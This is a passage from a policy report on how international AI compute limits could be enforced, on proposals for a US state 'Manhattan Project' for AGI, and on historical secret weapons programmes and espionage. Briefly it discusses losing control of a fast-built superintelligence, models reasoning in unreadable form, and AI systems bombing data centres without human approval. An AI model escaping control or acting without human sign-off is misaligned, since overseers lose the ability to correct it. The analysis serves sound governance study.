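The threat of attack has to work quickly. If an intelligence explosion takes only weeks, a few days' delay could let the violator copy its models and algorithms to another site before the attack. The evidence may also be less clear than a missile launch on radar, because experts might disagree about whether a training run is dangerous. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) raises a similar difficulty for a proposal to deter dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them.

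Forethought's main worry about Plan A is that nobody would carry out the threat to strike a violator. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that strikes first expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the country enforcing the agreement has to strike first, knowing it will lose its own data centres in return, so fear of retaliation would protect the violator.

The losses would be enormous. To prevent rapid rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because enforcing the agreement would take it from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but the reserves that would survive are divided as compute was before the agreement,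 with 8% in China and 80% in the United States.

A state might also use the threat for other purposes. If its economy depended less on AI than its rival's, it could trigger the destruction to weaken the rival. Friedman warns that making valuable sites vulnerable encourages seizure, sabotage or a hasty attack during a false alarm. The arrangement would be more complicated still with more than two powers. If Europe placed some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

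Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat to bomb them more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anyone intervened.

Keeping the stock of chips small may be a safer response. Forethought leans towards freezing compute at first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy a large stock that their economies had come to depend on. However, secret projects could copy the software improvements, which may also produce models that reason in a form people cannot read.

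One reader of the announcement wants to go further and have the chip factories dismantled. One of the scenario's authors replies that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage in Plan A but might give it a large advantage in a world with few other chips.

These criticisms apply most strongly to Plan A. In the hardwired pause, a growing stock of inference-only chips would do less to speed up a race.

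### A method that needs few chips

Every design for monitoring large clusters relies on the assumption that dangerous AI will need them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers could discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on data centres would delay this but not prevent it. The commenter wants governments to restrict the publication and teaching of advanced AI research, much as the United States has restricted knowledge of nuclear weapons and military radar.

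The human brain is the usual evidence that such a method is possible. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* puts the brain's computing speed at 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of one H100. Such estimates are rough, but at that speed a brain would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in its first 25 years (about 8 × 10^8 seconds). That is just below the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, which 2,000 H100s could reach in about two weeks.

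This does not mean anybody knows how to use those FLOP as well as a brain does. One of Plan A's authors argues in a comment that there have rarely been sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use. Researchers have long tried to imitate the brain without finding such a method. A reader of the announcement adds that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would keep small laboratories from making most important discoveries. Measurements of past efficiency gains can test this claim, but they cannot rule out an unprecedented discovery.

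The author says he would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into such discoveries. It might, because by the mid-2030s the scenario has vast numbers of AI systems working at the level of top human experts. Governments would supervise their research, but would have to recognise a dangerous idea before it spread.

Secrecy would not fully solve the problem. If only the US and Chinese governments knew the efficient method, each could still run it on a small hidden cluster, and neither could rely on chip counts to show that the other had not. Publishing restrictions would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI systems were safe. The commenter who proposes them mainly hopes to gain time, which monitoring large clusters could also do. But if the method arrived, a system based on large clusters would detect little.

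### Abuse of the system

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, argues that even if monitoring works and the agreement lasts, governments would have powerful new tools for repression. As quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), he objects that the plan's monitoring would catch states that break the agreement but would not prevent a state from abusing its own citizens.

The danger to privacy is greatest during inference. If most business, politics and personal advice pass through AI models, a government that can read the traffic can read almost everything. Under Plan A, companies would promise not to keep some users' data, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the strictest protection covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and a weaker form at most 100 million. Up to 100 billion could operate with neither. At that scale, about one in a million H100-equivalents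 would have the strictest protection.

The AI Futures Project replies that the US government can already see into data centres, take control of companies' production under emergency law and block the export of models. Network taps would let the public and other countries see more of what the government can see today. This reply is stronger for monitoring training than for monitoring private conversations. A commenter on the reply notes that US authorities must currently give a reason and compel companies to hand over users' records. Direct access to the hardware would remove one chance for a company or court to object.

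Another commenter asks why governments powerful enough to create the system would keep the parts that limit their own power. China and the United States need to inspect each other's training runs, but neither needs the other to protect its citizens' privacy. One of the scenario's authors accepts that the two governments could switch to a more authoritarian version. He argues that this could happen under the alternatives too, and that power shared among several countries and companies is less dangerous than power held by one. He also says the plan could work with much more private inference.

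The risk that monitoring will be abused depends partly on what the monitors can see. A body that counts chips and checks the size of training runs learns much less that it could use for repression than one that can read conversations. But a body that can switch chips off could still put pressure on a company or a country without reading anything.

### Costs to lawful users

Monitoring itself may be fairly cheap. The estimates in Kokotajlo's interview are less than $10 billion for the initial hardware and an extra 0.1–1% on the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) compares the rules to those for addictive medicines. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Its author, who contributed to Plan A, guesses that chips would cost a few percent more and that regulation of the industry would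 go from about average to among the heaviest. He admits that the rules for medicines cause paperwork and occasional shortages.

The limits that monitoring enforces would cost far more than the monitoring itself. The AI Futures Project expects its policies to cut AI companies' profits dramatically in the short run. Plan A would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A post on Astral Codex Ten calls this a genuine loss of freedom, though it suggests that rising training costs might end such releases anyway. The plan would instead make companies publish their algorithms, but the post concedes that a government could adopt the ban without this requirement.

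Phones and laptops would be exempt at first. The project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to link in secret. If production of consumer hardware nearly doubled, governments might tax it or require chips that cannot train AI. Owners of powerful home computers object, in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, to any built-in restriction on what their machines can do.

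Some critics predict that the rules would keep expanding. Manufacturers would design chips just below any legal limit, those chips would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would have to widen the rules to cover them. Defenders of monitoring reply that AI chips are specialised enough for regulators to set the limit well above ordinary hardware. That is plausible today, but the gap would narrow if ordinary hardware became powerful enough to train dangerous models.

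Severe controls may also create dangers. thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, accepts some controls on chips but argues that more severe measures carry greater risks. Whether those risks are worth taking depends on how likely a catastrophe is without the measures, and inspectors cannot measure that likelihood.

### What better technology could change

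| Objection | Type | What better technology could do | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| States lack a reason to keep the agreement | Feasibility | Show each state that its rival is not cheating | A state may expect to win a race |
| Nobody has settled who decides what is allowed | Feasibility | Give better evidence about risky methods | Governments may weigh the same evidence differently |
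| A pause makes a later race faster | Feasibility and desirability | Detect violations sooner; make chips that cannot train new models | Nobody may dare to punish a violator |
| A new method needs few chips | Feasibility | Help only if the method still needs a noticeable cluster | Small projects would look like ordinary computing |
| Governments abuse the system, or lawful users pay too much | Desirability | Check training without revealing private data; lower the cost of checks | Governments can remove safeguards, and limits on AI remain costly |

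Better technology would help most with privacy and the speed of detection. A device that confirms the size of a training run without revealing users' conversations would address much of the complaint about surveillance, if outsiders could check that nobody had altered the device.

Engineers could build off switches for data centres that need several countries' consent or ones that a single country can use, but governments would have to choose between them. Requiring consent would protect a data centre's owner from blackmail by one rival. But it would also slow the response to a violation, and a country that had broken the agreement would withhold its consent. Such a switch would therefore not work for mutually assured compute destruction, which requires each rival to be able to act alone and at once.

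## The case for a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project

The designs for monitoring, and most of the objections to them, assume that companies will keep training the most capable models. A third group of writers expects or wants governments to bring that training into a single state programme. Their model is the Manhattan Project, and most have the United States in mind. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to watch, but the most important would be a secret military one.

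### A forecast, a recommendation and a plan

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of such a project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at all cognitive tasks. He expected officials to act late and then suddenly, as they did over Covid in March 2020. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

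Aschenbrenner thought the government might hire the AI companies, as the Defense Department hires Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them, so it would not have to own them. He called his main claim a prediction, but he also argued for the project. He wrote that a private company cannot stop a determined foreign state from stealing its models, and that a chief executive should not command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argued that competing companies would find it hard to slow down together if a safety problem appeared, whereas a single project could use some of its lead time to solve the problem.

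In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The proposal led the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders ahead of those from other customers. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment plan. These measures would provide money and priority but would not by themselves merge the companies' research.

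*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined in more detail how a project might work. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data centre builders. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Much of their evidence is anonymous, though they also cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms. They want a new data centre designed to be secure from the start, because existing ones rely on Chinese components that could contain hidden flaws.

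Supporters of a government project also want the United States to disrupt rivals' projects. American intelligence agencies would first have to find those projects, so a government that chose to race would still need many of the methods that inspectors would use.

### How large the project could get

Berg and Ho (2025) estimate the possible size of a government AI project in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI. They assume that the government starts the project, pools most of the country's private AI compute, and spends a share of national income similar to that spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. They do not recommend such a project or predict that it will happen.

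At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), which was equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA, the space agency, received about 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger figure for three years. They assume that 80% of the money goes on hardware and that each dollar buys 30% more computing speed every year:

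- the spending buys as much hardware as 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × $244 billion ≈ $779 billion would buy at the starting price;
- at 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar, that hardware has a peak speed of 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice as much in 8-bit;
- at 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

Berg and Ho also extrapolate Nvidia's sales and the US share of the world's AI compute, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents. In 8-bit arithmetic, these would perform about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. They settle on a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and 200,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

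Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They expect the 27 million H100-equivalents to need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), or about 0.27 kilowatts each. Colossus 2 needs about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and the worldwide figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) work out at about 0.67. At those rates the project would need 18–23 GW. Epoch AI puts the total capacity of 99 large AI data centres, including cooling, at 20.4 GW. Berg and Ho probably get a lower figure because they reduce the power in line with the 40% utilisation, whereas data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average.

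Berg and Ho assume that the training run takes place at one site, so the amount of power it needs matters. They argue that the government could find 7.4 GW by taking over some of the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that developers plan to install in 2027, and by using emergency powers to speed up construction. Finding 20 GW in one place would be much harder. With hardware like that at Colossus 2 and 10% extra power for cooling, 7.4 GW would support about 8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. More efficient chips would raise that figure, but even without them the run would be over 100 times as large as any that Berg and Ho knew of in mid-2025.

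Other obstacles could delay the project. A war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips, and buying so many could raise their price. Developers also do trial runs before a large increase in scale, and more money cannot always shorten these runs.

### What companies have already built

In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Berg and Ho's project would therefore need about a third more computing capacity than the whole world had bought by then. No single site comes close:

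| Installation | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's project, end of 2027 | 27 |
| All AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 20.2 |
| Largest site at the end of 2027, if the record keeps doubling every seven months | 5.3 |
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | 1.5 |

The project would have about five times as much compute as the largest private site on that trend. This is close to Berg and Ho's estimate that pooling would multiply the compute of the largest American project by four or five. At the current rate, the largest site grows that much in about 16 months. Pooling would therefore give the government a head start of a year or so, but companies could eventually build a cluster as large.

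Money is a smaller difference. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, at roughly $100 billion a year. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, an average of about $52 billion a year, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. On these figures, the two companies have together committed more per year than the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would equal today.

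The federal government is spending comparatively little on the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research that officials liken to the Manhattan Project. According to a Russian news report, *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD will contribute over $1 billion, and the federal government is expected to contribute $100 million. A related computing network is meant to bring together 2 GW by 2030, less than twice the IT power of Colossus 2 today. As of late 2026, the government had not begun anything like the project Aschenbrenner described, though his deadline had not passed.

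### One owner instead of many

A single project would make some kinds of oversight easier. A site drawing several gigawatts would be almost impossible to hide, and it would be clear who was responsible for a forbidden run. To pool the country's chips, the government would first have to locate them, which would give it much of the register that chip tracking needs. It could also stop the largest American runs with one order, and no company would have to cut corners to keep up with another.

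Checking what the site was doing would be harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the likely precautions: thick walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection and constant monitoring of staff. Spies can learn about a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions, so the designers would try to conceal both. The same shielding would block the power sensors in the six-layer monitoring design, unless the two governments had agreed where to put them. Whistleblowing and interviews would also be less effective if staff could not speak freely to outsiders. Sella Nevo, an expert on protecting AI models, says the strictest rules need only cover the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models.

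The public would also learn less about a classified project. It would publish few of the permits, filings and announcements that outsiders now check against satellite images, and it might not name its researchers.

Congress might not know much more. Aschenbrenner points out that neither Congress as a whole nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's senior officials. Harris and Harris want safeguards like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. That chain of command is a poor model for their purpose because the US president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, as Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Gibbons also worries that company chiefs can release powerful models on their own authority. Moving the project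 into government would take that power from the chiefs, but would not necessarily divide it among more people.

A single site is also a better target. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that the more a state centralises its project for security, the more damage one military attack could do. Rivals would also have a strong reason to steal from it or sabotage it.

A government project on this scale would probably do more harm than good to an international agreement. Finding large sites is already easier than checking their use, and a secret state project would make that checking harder unless governments agreed on access before they built it.

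### The Manhattan Trap

The argument for racing depends on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument, then try to show that a race would be extremely dangerous if both were true.

An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

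- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The project might stay secret. Its size makes this unlikely.
- The rival might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Protecting the models from spies would stop a rival from keeping up by stealing them, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

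The same beliefs also imply a greater risk of losing control of the system. To stay ahead of every rival, it would have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave researchers little time to learn how to control it. If it could defeat the world's armies, losing control would be catastrophic. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. That would make it easier for them to stage a coup and end the democracy the project was meant to protect from a foreign dictatorship.

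The prediction of an attack is open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also opposes racing, but it says leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and calls it hard to imagine a state starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. It adds that this might change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. If governments are complacent, war is less likely, but there is also less reason to race against them.

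Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Monitoring could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

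The conclusion depends largely on the points assigned to each outcome. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before it held back too. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. A government that expects to win and to control the result may value racing alone that highly.

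### If a rival races anyway

Supporters of a state project argue that American restraint would achieve little if China went ahead. Harris and Harris say the race has already begun, and point to Chinese plans for infrastructure worth about $250 billion, adjusted for price differences.

This reply is hard to dismiss on Katzke and Futerman's own figures. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, the United States will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10%.

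Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and say that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has also loosened its controls on chip exports, which does not fit an all-out race. The small size of the known Chinese sites also suggests that there isn't one. This evidence cannot rule out a secret project, but Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

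Aschenbrenner hopes that a clear lead would let the United States slow down for safety and then set international rules. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that gave up their own projects. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that American leaders would use their lead for safety. The offer would also need monitoring, because the United States would want proof that those countries were not training superintelligence in secret.

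### An industry that already exists

The US government started the atomic bomb project and supervised all of it, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out. With AI, companies built the laboratories and clusters first. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says that Washington owned the Manhattan Project but is only a tenant in the Genesis Mission.

Berg and Ho's project would need most of the AI chips in the United States, and during a 100-day run those companies could not use the chips to answer customers' questions or write code for them. The Manhattan Project's use of bomb-grade uranium did not cause a similar disruption, because no large industry depended on it in 1942.

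Governments often get the military benefits of a technology without taking over the industry. Every modern air force needs steel, electricity and jet engines, but governments can let private firms produce most of these and keep only particular designs secret. The same arrangement could work for AI if its military value comes from adding secret data and tools to models that anyone can buy. It would work less well if a single model could do almost any military task by itself, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner expects.

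A government project would struggle to be both secret and commercial. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting sensitive information from a model that is online. A rival can also train a smaller model to imitate the original's answers. The government might therefore keep its best model off the market and lose the income that now helps to pay for private clusters. Hiring would also be difficult. By one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might not pass a security check. Other researchers might prefer a start-up to life on a remote base.

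R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control on principle and argues that every major technological revolution leads to demands for it. In June 2026 President Trump was exploring a more limited role for the state, in which it would take stakes in AI companies, according to Hale (2026) in *'It would make 'em rich'*. A minority stake would give the public a share of the profits, but the companies could still decide what to train.

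## Whether past state programmes of this size stayed secret

The Manhattan Project is evidence for both sides of the argument over whether large AI clusters can be hidden. It grew to more than 100,000 workers, and most Americans first heard of it after the bombing of Hiroshima. But Soviet intelligence learned of the plans before the project formally began, and later obtained its designs. Governments have since tried to hide other weapons programmes, some for a year or two and some for well over a decade. These cases suggest what gives a large project away and how long discovery takes.

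### How large the Manhattan Project was

The Manhattan Project was still mostly plans in late 1942. At its peak in June 1944 it had 125,310 employees, according to the personnel records used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many more people worked on it in total, because turnover was high. At Hanford, one of the main sites, about 20% of the construction workers left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one in every 250 Americans, had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

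An official history, which a reader quotes under Wellerstein's article, puts total spending at $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. That was about 0.7% of what the United States spent on the war. The table combines costs from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* with populations from the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

| Site | Main work | Cost to the end of 1945 | Population in 1945 |
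|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 75,000 |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | $390 million | 15,000, in the nearby town of Richland |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bomb | $74 million | 6,000 |

In the Manhattan Project, making the bomb's material took far more money, land and labour than designing the bomb. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, cost 16 times as much as Los Alamos, the design laboratory and the project's most famous site.

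The Manhattan Project used a lot of electricity. The army chose Oak Ridge partly for its large and reliable power supply, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge*. Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, later wrote that the site had used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this claim against the records. Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, an average of 269 MW, while the country generated about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours a month. The site's share was about 0.9%. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of its share of the regional supplier's capacity, about one-eighth.

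Colossus 2 has more than four times that much power for its computing hardware alone. But a forbidden training run could be much smaller. A cluster of 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three months and would draw about 30 MW, roughly a ninth of Oak Ridge's average. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $900 million, compared with about $30 billion for the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. The Manhattan Project is a fair comparison for the largest AI sites, but smaller secret programmes are a better guide to whether a cluster near a compute threshold could stay secret.

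### Who knew about it

The US government could hide the purpose of the Manhattan Project's sites but not their existence. In March 1944, after a holiday in New Mexico, a reporter wrote in a Cleveland newspaper about the "forbidden city" at Los Alamos. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* describes how counterintelligence agents investigated over 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorised people. Most seem to have been accidental. In 1943, agents heard that clergymen in the South were preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

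Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for when they funded the Manhattan Project. A few leaders knew about it, and the War Department took the money from general budgets for army engineering and war production. By February 1945 the secret had become hard to keep. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, reported that members had heard about the project from constituents, along with rumours of waste and expensive housing. A Senate committee under Harry Truman had wanted to visit Hanford, and the department had refused. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, the secretary of war persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry. Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945.

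Patterson told a House subcommittee that the project had already cost $1.2 billion, but declined to answer several other questions. One congressman, Engel, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he hoped would satisfy Engel for the time being. He also suggested letting a few discreet members of Congress tour the two main plants. Secrecy from Congress was weakening after less than three years, even though the country was at war and most members were willing to keep quiet.

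The project did stay secret from its wartime enemies. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), German physicists heard rumours and suspected that Britain or the United States was working on a bomb, but no German spy got inside the project. Rumours reached Japan too, but no Japanese spy got inside either.

The United States also knew little about Germany's atomic programme. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, notes that the German effort had foundered in the laboratory by mid-1942, but that the Americans did not learn this until an intelligence mission investigated in 1944. For about two years, they had been racing a programme that had already foundered. A state that cannot confirm that a rival has no secret project can waste a great deal of effort or take needless risks.

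### Spies and silent journals

Soviet intelligence first heard of British and American plans for an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its Manhattan District. The source was probably John Cairncross, who worked for a British official with access to the discussions. American counterintelligence caught several people who later tried to pass on information from laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but it missed others.

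The most valuable Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with a British team and passed detailed information on bomb design to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, another physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also spied there, and none of the three knew about the others. Most of the project's spies volunteered because they sympathised with communism. Los Alamos National Laboratory also lists a fourth spy there, the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019.

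*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that looks for lessons for AI in the history of the Manhattan Project, says that spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. It also says that the Soviets received the plutonium bomb's design from two people, which reassured them that it was not disinformation. Their first bomb was almost identical to the device the Americans had tested in July 1945.

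Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. The US Department of Energy says at least 12 to 18 months. David Holloway, who wrote a leading history of the Soviet bomb, thought that without spies Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. Michael Gordin questions whether spying saved any time, because the scientists checked the information so carefully, but accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. The case matters to a monitoring body because the Soviet Union learned the Manhattan Project's purpose, methods and progress from a few insiders, without needing to see the factories from outside.

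The project's own security officers did not realise this. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a 1944 internal history in which the officers concluded that they had stopped any substantial loss of information. A government that hides an AI cluster might be just as wrong about how well it has kept the secret, and one that knows this history may be less willing to try hiding one.

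A rough calculation shows how the risk of espionage grows with the number of insiders. Los Alamos employed around 2,000 people, and at least four of them, or about one in 500, spied for the Soviet Union. If members of a secret AI team were as likely to inform a rival, a team of 287, the number of contributors OpenAI named for GPT-4, would have a 56% chance of containing no informant [(1 − 1/500)^287]. For a team of 1,254, the number for Google DeepMind's Gemini, the chance would be 8%. The true rate could be much lower today, because communism attracted an unusual number of educated people in the 1930s and 1940s. It could also be higher, because other spies at Los Alamos may never have been discovered.

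Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, discovered the secret without an informant. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that recent American, British and German physics journals did not mention fission. He correctly inferred from this that scientists in those countries had begun secret work on fission, and urged Stalin to act.

The silence was partly deliberate. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how some physicists tried to restrict publication on chain reactions as early as spring 1939. TIME magazine reported the censorship itself, telling readers that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret and that *The Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

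Flyorov's letter may not have changed much, because Stalin already had reports from his spies. Abraham Pais's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, in Physics Today, cites a veteran of the Soviet project who thought the letter might have played some role in Stalin's decision to begin work on a bomb. Flyorov also could not have learned from the missing papers where the work was happening or how far it had got. Looking for missing papers would work less well on AI companies that already keep their best research to themselves, because outsiders would see a smaller drop in publications.

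### The bomb that came early

American intelligence was much less successful at judging the Soviet project. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, both thought the Soviets were ten years from success. In mid-1948, analysts judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

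According to a CIA history of the episode, analysts repeated the 1953 estimate five days before the test. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that they repeated it in a paper more than three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it. The analysts who wrote that paper had little contact with the scientists studying the evidence.

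The estimate was wrong even though the United States knew a good deal about the project. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how American and British intelligence followed German scientists whom the Soviets had recruited after the war. Intercepted letters placed a group of uranium specialists at Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. A factory in East Germany then received orders to make 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. The purity requirements showed that the calcium was for atomic work. The CIA then obtained shipping papers for three freight cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal. By then it was clear that the Soviets were trying to build a large reactor to make plutonium.

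The analysts knew about the project, its purpose and one of its main factories, but misjudged its progress. The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces their admission that they could not determine its exact status. They had also heard that Soviet leaders were unhappy with the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which may have made a late date seem more likely.

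Locating the other sites took longer. British analysts compared the weather that one group of German scientists described in their letters with Soviet weather charts, then studied train timetables for a journey one of the scientists had made. In 1951 the analysts placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, in the Urals. The reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb was in the same area, but the Soviet Union had tested that bomb two years earlier.

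The United States detected the Soviet test itself because a few officials had prepared for it. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether anyone was watching for a Soviet explosion. Physics Today (1996) reports that the Air Force fitted three squadrons of B-29 aircraft with filter-paper scoops to catch radioactive dust, and won approval for routine flights in October 1948, ten months before the test. On 9 September 1949 the head of the CIA sent Truman a memo, later highlighted by Foreign Policy, about abnormal radioactive contamination over the North Pacific. Scientists also found bomb debris in rainwater.

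Truman announced the test on 23 September. According to the History News Network, this shocked the Soviets, who did not know that the United States could detect a distant nuclear explosion. A state cannot plan around a detection method it does not know about, so monitors have a reason to keep some of their methods secret. But the aircraft could detect the bomb only after it had been tested, which was too late to stop the Soviets from building it.

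### Later secret programmes

The table compares six later cases. The entries for the Soviet, Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian programmes summarise the public record, and the sizes and dates are approximate. The time hidden runs until the public or foreign inspectors found out, except that it runs until the defector told British intelligence for the Soviet programme and until Israel destroyed the site for the Syrian one. Intelligence agencies sometimes knew much earlier.

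| Programme | Size | Time hidden | What exposed it | Stage when exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of staff at many sites | About 16 years, until 1989 | A senior scientist who defected to Britain | Producing weapons |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Thousands of staff | About nine years, until 1991 | Inspectors after the Gulf War, with a defector's help | Equipment running, but too little uranium for a bomb |
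| Iran's Natanz plant | Underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | About two years, until 2002 | An Iranian opposition group | Under construction |
| Iran's Fordow plant | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | About three years, until 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | Under construction |
| Syria's reactor | One reactor | About six years, until 2007 | Israeli intelligence, including photographs from inside | Nearly complete |
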